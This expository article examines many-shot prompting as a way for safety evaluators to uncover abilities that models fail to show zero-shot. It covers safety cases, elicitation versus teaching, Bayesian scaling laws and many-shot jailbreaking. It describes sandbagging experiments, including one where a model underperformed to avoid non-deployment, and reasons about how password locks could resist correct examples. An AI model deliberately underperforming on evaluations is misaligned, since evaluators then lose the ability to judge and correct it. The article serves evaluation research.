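# Many-shot prompting as a way to find hidden abilities in AI safety evaluations

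## The method and the question it is meant to answer

Many-shot prompting gives a large language model a prompt containing tens, hundreds or thousands of solved examples of a task, followed by one unsolved example for the model to complete. The solved examples change how the model responds without changing its weights, the numerical parameters produced by training. Most users of the technique want better answers on ordinary tasks such as sorting customer messages or translating. Safety evaluators, who test AI models for dangerous abilities, use it to learn whether a model can do something that it fails to do when simply asked.

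When a model scores low on a dangerous-capability test, it may be unable to do the task, or the prompt may have failed to bring the ability out. Prompts matter a good deal. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated, although the weights were the same for every user. Evaluators call the effort to get a model's best performance "elicitation", and a low score obtained without much of it is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

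These low scores matter because they can support a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to deploy. One common component of a safety case is the inability argument, which *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) defines as the claim that a system cannot perform some set of tasks even if no human tries to prevent it. The paper adds that developers at the time relied mainly on such claims to show that their systems could not cause a catastrophe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expects inability arguments to stop being central once models cross dangerous thresholds, because developers must then argue that the abilities will do no unacceptable harm. Developers may still claim that a model lacks a particular ability, and that argument can be no stronger than the elicitation behind it.

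*Safety Cases* (2024) sets out the standard structure. A red team, which plays the attacker, lists ways users or the AI system itself could cause unacceptable outcomes. It then designs proxy tasks, chosen so that a system that fails them could not carry out those plans either. The system must fail these tasks even after fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the weights, for example on human demonstrations of the task. The argument also depends on the premise that fine-tuning reliably brings out the ability if the system has it.

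Many evaluators cannot fine-tune the model they are testing. For example, OpenAI's developer documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists fine-tuning as "Not supported" for that model. Many-shot prompting requires only the ability to send the model a long prompt, which is most of its appeal for outside testers.

A demonstration, or shot, is one worked example of the task with its answer. Zero-shot prompting gives the model no demonstrations, only the question and perhaps instructions, and few-shot prompting gives it a handful. "Many-shot" has no agreed lower limit. *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting* (Upasani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for hundreds or thousands of demonstrations, but a safety evaluator with few solved examples may have only tens. In-context learning is the general term for a change in the model's behaviour caused by material in the prompt, with the weights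 kept fixed.

### Possessing an ability and exhibiting it

Saying that a test missed an ability requires an account of what it means for a model to have an ability without showing it. Greenblatt and colleagues offer an informal account and say they know of no rigorous one. A model *exhibits* an ability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It *possesses* the ability if it exhibits it for some "reasonable" prompt, meaning a prompt that does not itself effectively provide the ability. In their example of translating single words from French to English, a prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that contains a French-English dictionary is not, because the dictionary supplies the translations. An ability is hidden from an evaluator when a reasonable prompt would bring it out but the evaluator does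 not know that prompt.

On this definition, one good prompt is enough to show that a model has an ability, but showing that it lacks one means ruling out every reasonable prompt, including odd ones nobody has thought of. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that people keep discovering new prompts that get around models' safety training. Prompting therefore gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, build the same point into a statistical model of testing. Their estimate of how dangerous a system is equals the highest level of danger that any test has detected, so imperfect tests can only lower it.

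The definition also covers fewer abilities than some safety cases need to rule out. It leaves out abilities that a model would gain from a little fine-tuning, which people with access to the weights could do. The inability argument in *Safety Cases* covers a system that its developer has released openly with every restriction removed. An evaluator could therefore show, in principle, that a model lacks an ability in this sense without showing what the safety case requires.

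The dictionary clause is a problem for many-shot prompting. Three French words with their English equivalents show the model what the evaluator wants, but it still has to translate every other word itself. Thirty thousand such pairs are a dictionary, and nothing in the prompt's format marks the point where examples of the task become one.

A long prompt can teach a model an ability it did not have, as happened with Kalamang, a Papuan language with fewer than 200 speakers. According to Google's *Long context*, a guide for developers, a Gemini model learned to translate from English into Kalamang from a prompt that held a 500-page reference grammar, a dictionary and about 400 sentences with their translations. The quality was similar to that of a human learner with the same materials. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2024) found that almost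 all of the improvement from the grammar book came from its parallel sentences, which serve as demonstrations, and found no evidence that the models could make effective use of its grammatical explanations. An evaluator who ran such a prompt and concluded that the model had a hidden ability to translate into Kalamang would be wrong, since the model had not seen the language before.

A defender of the method could argue that whether a long prompt reveals an ability or teaches it matters little for safety, since the model is dangerous either way in the hands of anyone who can write the prompt. This is partly right, but a person who can write several hundred correct solutions to a dangerous task already has much of the ability in question, so the model adds less than its score suggests. The argument is stronger when the demonstrations are public or much easier than the test problems. In either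 case, the evaluator needs to control for taught answers before concluding that the prompt revealed a hidden ability.

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a way to measure whether fine-tuning elicits an ability or teaches it. The measure is the number of bits of generalizable information a model absorbs from its training examples. A model that already has the components of a task absorbs less from additional examples, while one that has to learn the concepts from scratch shows increasing returns as the basic ability forms. This pattern would help evaluators tell eliciting from teaching, but the result is about training, and prompting leaves no updated weights to inspect.

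### The procedure on a harmless task

Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, ran the procedure on several ordinary datasets, including Banking-77. This dataset consists of messages from bank customers, each with one of 77 labels for what the customer wants, such as "top up failed" or "lost or stolen card". The model has to give the right label for a new message.

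The evaluator first collects solved examples to use as demonstrations. Banking-77 comes with 10,003 of them. The test questions have to stay out of the prompt, and Bertsch and colleagues drew 250 from a separate test set. A test question that nearly repeats a demonstration also measures very little if the task rewards lookup. In *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024) found that on some tasks a model does well merely by finding the demonstrations most similar to the question, while other tasks require understanding all the examples together. Upasani and colleagues, who also used Banking-77, kept any message with the same text as the test question out of the prompt.

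The evaluator then puts every demonstration in the same template, with the customer's message followed by its label. The new message comes last, with its label left blank. Google's guide also recommends placing the question at the end of a long prompt. For translation, *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026) uses two lines per demonstration: the name of the source language and a sentence in it, then the name of the target language and the translation. The order of the demonstrations can also affect accuracy. Bertsch and colleagues shuffled the training set ten times, took the first *n* examples from each shuffle and averaged the results. When they instead grouped the demonstrations by label, accuracy on a similar dataset with 151 labels fell by 25.7 percentage points at 1,169 demonstrations, so an evaluator who groups them this way could miss a hidden ability.

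The evaluator then runs the same test questions with different numbers of demonstrations. Upasani and colleagues went from 77 demonstrations, one for each label, to 5,390. The accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model rose, then levelled off at about 50 to 70 demonstrations per label, while a 70-billion-parameter model did worse with the largest number than with smaller ones. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) concludes that prompt length alone can lower scores. Padding the prompt with further material first raised scores but eventually pushed them below those of a prompt with no demonstrations. Bertsch and colleagues found no significant harm from filling the context window on nearly all of their datasets, so the effect depends on the task and the model. An evaluator who tries only the longest prompt that fits may still report a score below the zero-shot score and mistake it for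 the best the model can do.

Scoring is simple on this task because each label is either right or wrong. Bertsch and colleagues also restricted the software so that the model could output only valid labels, which removes one source of error but also hides one source of improvement, as the next part explains. The result is a curve of accuracy against the number of demonstrations. For elicitation, the interesting quantity is the gap between zero-shot accuracy and the highest accuracy on the curve. Ideally, evaluators choose the best number of demonstrations using different questions from those used to measure the gap.

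Many-shot prompting was impractical until recently because context windows were too small. A context window is the most text a model can take in at once, measured in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. According to Google's guide, earlier models could process only 8,000 tokens, and later ones accepted 32,000 and then 128,000 before Gemini reached 1 million. A Banking-77 demonstration averages about 27 tokens, so an 8,000-token window holds fewer than 300 of them. The whole training set takes roughly 274,000 tokens, which fits easily in the windows of today's leading models. GPT-6 Astra has a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which the input may fill 922,000. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives 1 million tokens for that model, or roughly 555,000 words. At the upper end, Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) announced a window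 of 4 million tokens in December 2026.

The supply of solved examples is a bigger obstacle than cost. At OpenAI's list prices for GPT-6 Astra, sending 1,000 Banking-77 demonstrations with each of 250 test questions would cost around $70 for the demonstrations, or about a tenth of that if the evaluator stores and reuses the repeated part of the prompt. *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024), a study of 18 datasets, concludes that long windows have shifted the difficulty from selecting the best examples to collecting enough of them, and that some datasets have too few examples to fill the window. The study covered ordinary tasks, and correct worked solutions to dangerous ones are presumably much harder to get. If each solution runs to several thousand tokens, even a million-token window holds only a few hundred.

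### Why a model may score low without demonstrations

The model may misread the task or the format. If a prompt asks for the purpose of a bank customer's message without listing the 77 labels, the model will give sensible descriptions that the scoring software marks wrong. Demonstrations show the model which labels are expected. Bertsch and colleagues saw this when they ran two of the strongest models of the time, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Llama 3.1 405B, without restricting the output to valid labels. Accuracy rose with the number of demonstrations and soon levelled off, while the number of invalid labels kept falling. They attribute at least part of the gain to better knowledge of which labels exist. The models could presumably already tell what a customer wanted but could not have guessed the dataset's names for it, so whether this counts as a hidden ability depends on how one describes the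 ability.

A model may also understand the task and decline to do it. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and this refusal training often covers the questions in a dangerous-capability test. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, measured knowledge and refusal separately on twelve commercial models in the chemical and biological domain. They tested knowledge with multiple-choice questions and resistance with a red-team agent that kept up the pressure over several turns. Models with comparable knowledge differed markedly in how well they resisted, so a refusal is a poor guide to what a model knows. Some refusals came from filters in the surrounding service, which silently dropped requests at rates of up to 78.6% in one case. If an evaluator records those as wrong answers, the score reflects the filter's behavior rather than the model's knowledge.

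Unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, is harder to classify. If it works, the low score reflects a true inability. But Greenblatt and colleagues cite a growing body of work finding that many unlearning techniques only hide the knowledge. In that case, the model resembles one that declines to answer, except that it gives a bad answer instead of none.

The remaining possibility is sandbagging, in which the model performs below its true ability in an evaluation, either through its own strategy or because someone trained it to. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critical review of research on scheming by AI systems, describes two experiments on the strategic kind. In one, researchers told a model to give wrong answers wherever a correct answer might provide dangerous information, and it got questions wrong that it answered correctly under other instructions.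 In the other, they gave a model the goal of advancing mathematical research and told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of its answers right. It scored lower than without that warning, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. The first experiment is close to plain obedience. The second is more troubling because nobody told the model to fail, although the researchers had given it both the goal and a reason to underperform. The experiments show that models can underperform on purpose, but not how often they do so unprompted.

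Demonstrations can teach a model a label scheme, and a long run of answered questions might plausibly make it less likely to refuse. Sandbagging poses a different problem for evaluators because the model already knows the right answer and has a reason to withhold it. Seeing more right answers teaches it nothing, so if many-shot prompting works on such a model, it must work in some other way. Few natural cases of sandbagging are known, so researchers have mostly studied the question on password-locked models, which they train to perform badly unless a set string or format appears in the prompt.

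## Theory: how examples in a prompt change what a model does

According to the best-developed account, examples can improve a model's answers without adding to its knowledge by changing its estimate of which task it is facing. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) traces this to pretraining, when a model learns to predict ordinary text. A document usually keeps to one subject and style, so a model predicts the text better if it infers what kind of document it is reading. On this view, the model treats a prompt full of solved examples as another document and infers what the examples have in common.

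Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) turned the idea into an equation for how performance changes with the number of examples, in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*. The equation separates what a model is inclined to do from what it knows how to do, a distinction evaluators need to interpret a low score.

### The two-task law

Suppose a model can respond to a question either by doing the task that the examples demonstrate or by doing something else, such as giving poor answers. Before it sees any examples, it gives these two options prior weights ρ₊ and ρ₋, which add up to 1. P₊ is the probability of the demonstrated answer if the model does the demonstrated task, and P₋ is the probability of that same answer if it does the alternative.

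Bayes' theorem gives the rule for updating the weights: multiply each one by the probability that its task assigned to what came next, then rescale. After one example the weights stand in the ratio ρ₊P₊ to ρ₋P₋. After *n* examples, if all are equally informative, each weight has picked up the same factor *n* times. Real examples vary in how much they tell the model, so Arora and colleagues multiply *n* by an efficiency K, which they estimate from data. An efficiency of 0.05 means that twenty examples do the work of one full update. The odds for the demonstrated task are then:

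odds after *n* examples = (ρ₊ / ρ₋) × (P₊ / P₋)ᴷⁿ

Both tasks contribute to the next answer in proportion to their weights. If *w* is the weight on the demonstrated task after *n* examples, which equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, then:

probability of the demonstrated answer = *w* P₊ + (1 − *w*) P₋

This is the whole law for two tasks. The general version allows any number of tasks, but the number of unknowns grows with the square of the number of tasks, so in practice Arora and colleagues group the alternatives together.

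Suppose a model's prior odds for the demonstrated task are one in a million, with P₊ = 0.8 and P₋ = 0.4. Each full update doubles the odds.

| Examples at K = 1 | Examples at K = 0.05 | Odds for the demonstrated task | Probability of the demonstrated answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1,000,000 | 0.400 |
| 10 | 200 | about 1 to 1,000 | 0.400 |
| 15 | 300 | about 1 to 30 | 0.413 |
| 20 | 400 | about 1 to 1 | 0.605 |
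| 25 | 500 | about 34 to 1 | 0.788 |
| 30 | 600 | about 1,000 to 1 | 0.800 |

The first ten examples raise the odds a thousandfold but don't visibly change the score. Nearly all of the visible improvement comes between the 15th and 25th examples. If the law is right, an evaluator who stops after ten examples because the score hasn't improved has learned very little.

Setting the odds to one gives the number of examples needed to reach the midpoint as log(ρ₋/ρ₊) / [K log(P₊/P₋)]. This number depends on the logarithm of the prior odds, so when P₊/P₋ is 2, suppressing a behaviour a thousand times harder adds only ten examples at K = 1, or 200 at K = 0.05. How well the examples distinguish between the two tasks matters far more. Lowering P₊/P₋ from 2 to 1.1 moves the midpoint from 20 examples to about 145 at K = 1, and from 400 to about 2,900 at K = 0.05.

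As the number of examples grows, the score levels off at P₊. If a model would only guess on a four-option test even when fully engaged in the task, its P₊ is 0.25, and adding examples can't raise its score above that. Under the law, examples can therefore make up for a low prior but not for missing knowledge.

This last point is an assumption of the law, which fixes the list of tasks and the value of P₊ in advance. The Gemini model that learned to translate into Kalamang from its prompt had no such task beforehand, and the law has no term for learning a new task. So the law describes elicitation alone, and a good fit does not rule out that the examples also taught the model something new.

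Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, give a decomposition that allows for both. They measure the benefit of a context by how many fewer bits are needed to encode the correct answers to new questions. On average, this reduction equals the information about the answer that the model retains from the context, plus a "prior repair", minus a loss for whatever the model fails to use. Prior repair corrects the model's general expectations about outputs, such as the format and the set of labels. A context that contains no information about the question can still provide prior repair. Chlon and Huang use this to explain an earlier finding that demonstrations with random labels help.

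As a control, an evaluator can run the same prompt with the examples' answers shuffled. Any improvement that remains comes from the form of the examples. The rest is harder to interpret, because correct answers can help the model recognize a task it already knows as well as teach it a new one. The control therefore separates the effects of format and content, but the evaluator still cannot tell whether the content elicited an ability or taught it.

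### The rival power law

The main competitor comes from *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a study of prompts that use many answered harmful questions to overcome refusal training. It describes the model's error, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability of the demonstrated answer:

error = C *n*⁻ᵅ + E

E is the error that remains no matter how many examples the prompt contains, C sets the size of the improvement, and α sets its speed. Arora and colleagues report two justifications for this power-law form. Power laws describe many other aspects of language models, and they also arise in some simplified models of attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer use earlier text.

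The two laws have opposite implications for whether an evaluator should add more examples when the first few bring no improvement. Under the power law, each tenfold increase in examples reduces error by less than the one before, so if going from one example to ten achieved nothing, going from ten to a thousand will achieve little. Under the Bayesian law, performance may still rise suddenly after many more examples.

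Arora and colleagues also fitted two curves that level off at both ends, a "bounded" power law and a logistic function. Neither has a theoretical basis, and each can match the data more easily than the power law because it has one more adjustable number per task.

### Small models with known tasks

To test the laws in a setting with a known ground truth, Arora and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on synthetic text, using a design from Xie and colleagues. Five hidden Markov models, which are random processes that emit symbols according to an unseen state, each generated a fifth of the text and represented one task. The transformers had between 1 and 16 layers, or roughly 8 to 114 million parameters. Each test prompt contained short sequences from one process, and the researchers recorded the probability that the transformer gave to the correct last symbol of each sequence.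 Transformers with fewer than three layers did not learn in context, and the researchers left them out of the averages.

The fitted priors were noisy but roughly equal, as they should have been. Efficiency K rose with the length of each example, which makes sense because a longer sequence reveals more about the process that generated it. In this setting, at least, the parameters measure roughly what their names suggest.

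The fit errors below are the typical gap between the curve and the data, divided by the average of the data, so an error of 0.03 means the curve is typically off by about 3% of that average.

| Law | Synthetic text, whole curve | Synthetic text, predicted from the first 5% | After supervised suppression | After preference training | Seven real models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.0279 | 0.0493 | 0.0704 | 0.0852 | 0.1628 |
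| Power | 0.0274 | 0.0621 | 0.0695 | 0.0847 | 0.1675 |
| Bounded power | 0.0272 | 0.1138 | 0.0687 | 0.0839 | 0.1637 |
| Logistic | 0.0268 | 0.0814 | 0.0684 | 0.0834 | 0.1599 |

The Bayesian law is clearly best only when it is used to predict the rest of the curve from the first 5%, which is the case that would matter most to an evaluator with few examples. But given the first 10%, the power law does slightly better on average (0.042 against 0.044).

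To imitate safety training, the researchers then suppressed some of the tasks and tried to bring them back with examples. In one experiment they fine-tuned the transformers on text from a single process, which made the other four the unwanted behaviours. Small amounts of this supervised training shifted the prior sharply towards the favoured process and left knowledge of the others largely intact. Larger amounts also reduced P₊ for the unwanted processes. Larger transformers needed more training before their priors moved.

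The other experiment used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of outputs and widens the probability gap between the preferred output and the rejected one. DPO lowered P₊ for every process, including the one it was meant to favour. This is a known side effect, since the gap can widen while both probabilities fall.

These are two different ways to get a low zero-shot score. After light supervised training, enough examples should restore the behaviour almost completely. After DPO or heavy supervised training, the curve levels off lower, and the evaluator sees only part of the original ability. Even then, a low fitted P₊ shows only that examples failed to bring the ability out, and further training might still recover it. The fits also get worse as suppression gets heavier. For supervised training, the Bayesian law's average error rose from about 0.03 at the smallest amount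 of training to 0.11 at the largest, so the fitted parameters are least reliable for the most heavily suppressed models.

### Models people use

Arora and colleagues next fitted the laws to seven instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Llama families, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. They used two reasoning benchmarks, three personality questionnaires with the answers a manipulative, narcissistic or psychopathic person would give, and a set of harmful requests with compliant answers. For each pairing of model and dataset, they built 50 prompts that filled the context window, then discarded the last tenth of each because many models got worse near the end.

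The Bayesian law does not clearly fit these models better than the other laws do. The logistic function, which has no theory behind it, had the lowest average error, and most differences between laws were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues say their results are compatible with a Bayesian explanation but do not prove it. They do argue against the plain power law, however, because curves that level off at both ends generally fit real models better. They infer that the simplified models of attention behind the power law do not capture the real mechanism.

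The errors behind these averages also varied widely. The Bayesian law's error ranged from under 0.01 to about 0.11 on the personality questionnaires. On harmful requests, it ranged from 0.19 for Llama 3.1 8B to 1.21 for Gemma 2B, where the typical error was larger than the average value being predicted. The other laws did about as badly. None of the laws compared describes the harmful-requests dataset well, though it is the dataset in the study closest to what dangerous-capability evaluators work with.

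The last experiment compared Llama 3.1 8B before (Base) and after (Instruct) it was trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. Instruct had lower priors on the unsafe behaviours, but with enough examples the probability it assigned to them still approached 1. Arora and colleagues conclude that this training lowers the model's prior on harmful behaviour but does not remove its knowledge of the task.

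Their fitted values suggest that training changed all three quantities, which does not fit so simple an account. On harmful requests, the ceiling P₊ fell by more than half, from 0.85 for Base to 0.39 for Instruct. On the personality questionnaires, P₊ rose from 0.53–0.63 for Base to 0.98–1.00 for Instruct, while K fell from 0.11–0.16 to 0.03–0.07.

The lower ceiling on harmful requests may come from how the answers were scored. To avoid needing a separate program to detect refusals, the researchers measured only the probability that the answer would open with the words "Here is how". A model would therefore score low if it complied in other words, and high if it opened with that phrase and then wrote nonsense. The fall from 0.85 to 0.39 could reflect lasting refusals or a change in phrasing, and it is weak evidence about whether the model knows the harmful subject matter. For Instruct, K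 lay between 0.026 and 0.067 on all four unsafe-behaviour datasets, so the slower column of the worked example, where nothing happens until the prompt contains hundreds of examples, is realistic.

### How Bayesian the models are

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) improves on the earlier version of the theory by dropping the assumption that every example counts equally. It models the log odds after N examples as *b* + γN¹⁻ᵅ, where *b* is the log prior odds, γ is the strength of the evidence and α makes each further example count for less. On five personality datasets, the formula's predictions for held-out data from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct correlated with the measured probabilities at 0.98. The formula also predicted how many examples the demonstrated behaviour would need to overtake the default one,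 with a correlation of 0.97.

A low prior takes more examples to overcome when each new example adds less evidence than the last. Suppose, for illustration, that evidence grows with the square root of the number of examples, and that the first example doubles the odds. Overcoming prior odds of one in a million then takes about 400 examples, and overcoming odds of one in a billion takes about 900. Under the simple law at K = 1, the same odds took about 20 and 30 examples.

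Bigelow and colleagues also shifted the prior without changing the examples. They used activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations to push it towards some behaviour. Steering moved the curve as a change in *b* would, so the same behaviour appeared after fewer examples. This supports the Bayesian account better than a good fit alone, because it shows that something corresponding to the prior can change separately from the evidence. But the researchers deliberately chose behaviours that they expected a capable model to adopt almost completely within 128 examples, so their results show the shape of the curve when examples work, but not how often they fail.

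Language models are not literally Bayesian. A Bayesian learner that treats its examples as interchangeable reaches the same conclusion whatever their order, but language models are sensitive to order, as shown by the accuracy they lost when Banking-77-style demonstrations were grouped by label. *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a second failure, which Falck and colleagues first reported in 2024 on artificial tasks such as random number generation. A coherent Bayesian forecaster should not expect its forecast to drift in a known direction as it draws more samples from that forecast. Kim and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly with its earlier answers in the context. Its average forecast drifted for about the first five answers and then settled.

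How much these failures matter depends on their size. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) measured the gap between the predictions of two Qwen2.5 models and the exact Bayesian answer on tasks resembling coin flips and rolls of a four-sided die. After 256 observations, the gap was 0.011 to 0.039 bits per prediction. With few observations, the predictions were also closer to the Bayesian answer than to the observed frequencies. The approximation is therefore good for very simple tasks, but it may not hold as well for a long chemistry problem.

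### In-context learning as implicit fine-tuning

Another line of work compares the mechanisms behind prompting and fine-tuning. Fine-tuning usually works by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the training answers more probable. In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) argued that attention to examples has the same mathematical form as gradient descent, and reported that prompting and fine-tuning change a model's behaviour in similar ways on real tasks. If prompting and fine-tuning were equivalent, an evaluator without access to the weights could use prompting instead and lose nothing, and the safety-case premise about fine-tuning would also apply to long prompts.

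Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, give the strongest recent argument for the connection. In a transformer layer, attention produces a vector for the current position, and the next step multiplies that vector by a fixed weight matrix W. Let *a* be the vector when the question stands alone and *a* + *d* the vector when examples come before it. With the examples present, the layer computes W(*a* + *d*). It would compute exactly the same thing without them if W had an extra term:

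ΔW = (W*d*)*a*ᵀ / ‖*a*‖²

Multiplying ΔW by *a* gives W*d*, the contribution of the examples, so the examples have the same effect on the output as a particular small change to the weights. Dherin and colleagues checked a full version of this result in a 10-layer transformer trained on regression problems, and the two computations agreed to about one part in a million. They also fine-tuned a transformer on the same examples they had put in its prompt. The weight changes implied by the prompt pointed in much the same direction as those from fine-tuning and reduced the error at a similar rate.

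The result is weaker than it sounds, and Dherin and colleagues give most of the reasons themselves. The identity holds for any prompt and any weights, including those of an untrained network, so it cannot by itself show that the prompt taught or elicited anything. Any series of additions to a matrix can be written as gradient descent on a suitably chosen objective. ΔW also depends on the question through *a*, whereas fine-tuning makes one change that applies to every question. The evidence that the changes track a meaningful objective comes from small models doing regression.

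Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, did not find an equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent in LLaMA 7B, a model trained on ordinary text. Standard gradient descent averages over all the examples and so ignores their order, while order affected the model's in-context answers. Variants of gradient descent that depend on order were less sensitive to it than prompting was. The two methods also made different words more probable. On a news-classification task, fine-tuning gave 42% accuracy with 8 examples and 69% with 512, and it took those hundreds of examples to match what prompting achieved with a few. They also point out that one well-known proof of equivalence requires certain weight matrices to be more than 99.99% zeros, and LLaMA's have far fewer.

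Their comparison stops at eight demonstrations because the model's context window is short, so it does not show whether prompting and fine-tuning converge with hundreds. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 16 demonstrations on two safety-trained models. As the researchers added harmful questions with answers to the prompt, the internal representation of a fixed harmful request moved step by step from the region typical of harmful requests towards that of harmless ones. They interpret this as implicit fine-tuning. However, their proof assumes that the prompt acts like a small gradient step, and the same drift would occur if the model were steadily accumulating evidence for a different task.

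The two accounts are compatible, since one describes the result of processing the examples and the other describes a possible mechanism. The evidence does not show that a long prompt will find every ability that fine-tuning would find.

### A model trained to answer badly after correct examples

Neither Arora and colleagues nor Bigelow and colleagues tested a model trained to keep answering badly after a run of correct examples, so what follows about sandbagging is an inference from the law's equations.

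The first case is a model that has simply learned to give wrong answers. A correct answer is improbable under the "answer badly" task, so P₋ is low. Each correct example is therefore strong evidence against that task, and the law predicts that the model will soon switch to answering well.

If the model's training included prompts in which a bad answer followed correct examples, as some researchers have arranged for password-locked models, the task it has learned is "whatever came before, answer the last question badly unless the password is present". Correct examples are as probable under this task as under the honest task, so the ratio used to update the odds is 1 for each example. The odds therefore stay at their prior value however many examples the prompt contains, although the password would change them at once.

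In the law, P₋ measures both how well the alternative task predicts the examples and how likely that task is to produce the demonstrated answer when the model responds. These are the same number for an ordinary task, but with the lock, the value is high for the examples and low for the final answer.

Real training would probably leave some difference between the two tasks, but a small difference may not help. With prior odds of one in a million, a ratio of 1.01 and K = 0.05, the midpoint is at about 28,000 examples. The lock could also fail for reasons the law doesn't cover, for example because the model saw only short prompts in training and behaves differently with long ones.

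A model that deliberately underperforms might be in a similar position without any special training. If it treats the prompt as a test, correct solutions from the tester are to be expected and give it no reason to stop withholding its own. Presenting the examples as the model's own earlier answers in the conversation might work better, because a model trying to hide an ability probably wouldn't have given them.

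The two theories make different predictions here. Under the Bayesian account, a lock could withstand any number of correct examples in the prompt but fail after fine-tuning on the same examples, because fine-tuning can change the lock itself. If in-context learning were a form of fine-tuning, a lock that withstood one should also withstand the other.

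## Experiments on ordinary tasks: how much more examples help

On ordinary tasks, where nobody has trained the model to refuse or to hide anything, the first few demonstrations usually bring most of the improvement. Adding more helps on some tasks, changes nothing on others and fairly often lowers the score. These experiments show how the score changes as demonstrations are added under these conditions, and how easily an evaluator can miss the highest score. They can't show whether demonstrations would uncover a hidden dangerous ability.

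The table below draws on two studies. Upasani and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B with 0, 4, 16 and 32 demonstrations. Ou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdapShot*, tested Qwen2.5-7B with 0, 8, 256 and 512 demonstrations, and with 1,024 where memory allowed. Scores are the percentage of answers that exactly match the correct one, except for translation, which is scored with BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation.

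| Task | Model | No demonstrations | Highest score | Most demonstrations tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information extraction (FDA) | Llama 3.3 70B | 39.7 | 89.7 at 32 | 89.7 at 32 |
| Information extraction (SWDE) | Llama 3.3 70B | 74.2 | 96.4 at 32 | 96.4 at 32 |
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | Llama 3.3 70B | 38.8 | 93.7 at 4 | 93.5 at 32 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | Llama 3.3 70B | 87.6 | 94.8 at 16 | 94.8 at 32 |
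| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | Llama 3.3 70B | 48.0 | 51.9 at 4 | 48.8 at 32 |
| English to German | Llama 3.3 70B | 34.5 | 37.5 at 32 | 37.5 at 32 |
| Does a sentence answer a question? (QNLI) | Qwen2.5-7B | 20.3 | 78.0 at 256 | 66.7 at 1,024 |
| Is a sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | Qwen2.5-7B | 16.9 | 55.0 at 1,024 | 55.0 at 1,024 |
| Everyday physical reasoning (PIQA) | Qwen2.5-7B | 29.8 | 56.0 at 256 | 52.2 at 512 |
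| Reading comprehension (SQuAD v2) | Qwen2.5-7B | 9.5 | 30.9 at 256 | 23.6 at 512 |
| Arithmetic word problems (SVAMP) | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.6 | 45.6 at 512 | 45.6 at 512 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | Qwen2.5-7B | 45.6 | 58.1 at 512 | 58.1 at 512 |
| Mathematics (MathQA) | Qwen2.5-7B | 1.2 | 48.3 at 256 | 23.2 at 512 |

Answer format probably explains much of the improvement in the Qwen rows. QNLI, CoLA and PIQA questions each have two possible answers, so guessing should score about 50%. Qwen2.5-7B scored 17% to 30% on these tasks without demonstrations, almost certainly because it often wrote something the scoring software did not accept as an answer. With hundreds of demonstrations it reached 55% on CoLA and 56% on PIQA, which is still close to guessing. The demonstrations may have done little more than show the model which words to write, even though a rise from 17% to 55% looks like successful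 elicitation.

On ARC-Challenge, Llama 3.3 70B scored 39% with no demonstrations and 94% with four. Four solved questions can't teach a school science curriculum, so the model must have already known the material, and the first test understated its ability. A better zero-shot prompt might have raised the score just as much. The gain from demonstrations therefore depends on how good the evaluator's zero-shot prompt was.

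### Where larger numbers help

Large numbers of demonstrations help most reliably when a task has many labels. In *Compressing Many-Shots in In-Context Learning*, Khatri, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) used five classification datasets with between 6 and 151 labels. They filled about 6,000 tokens with demonstrations for Mistral 7B and 3,000 for Gemma 2 2B, then cut the budget to between a third and an eighth. Accuracy fell, often by more than 20% to 30%. An eighth of Mistral's budget holds roughly 28 to 38 demonstrations. Four of the five datasets have more labels than that, so in those four some labels never appeared in the prompt.

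Thousands of demonstrations did not make up for a lack of instruction training. On Banking-77, Upasani and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with and without that training. Given 5,390 demonstrations, the base model reached 35.9% and the instruction-trained model reached 82.3%. A base model's score could therefore greatly understate what the instruction-trained model can do, even though evaluators may prefer to test the base model because it has no refusal training to get around.

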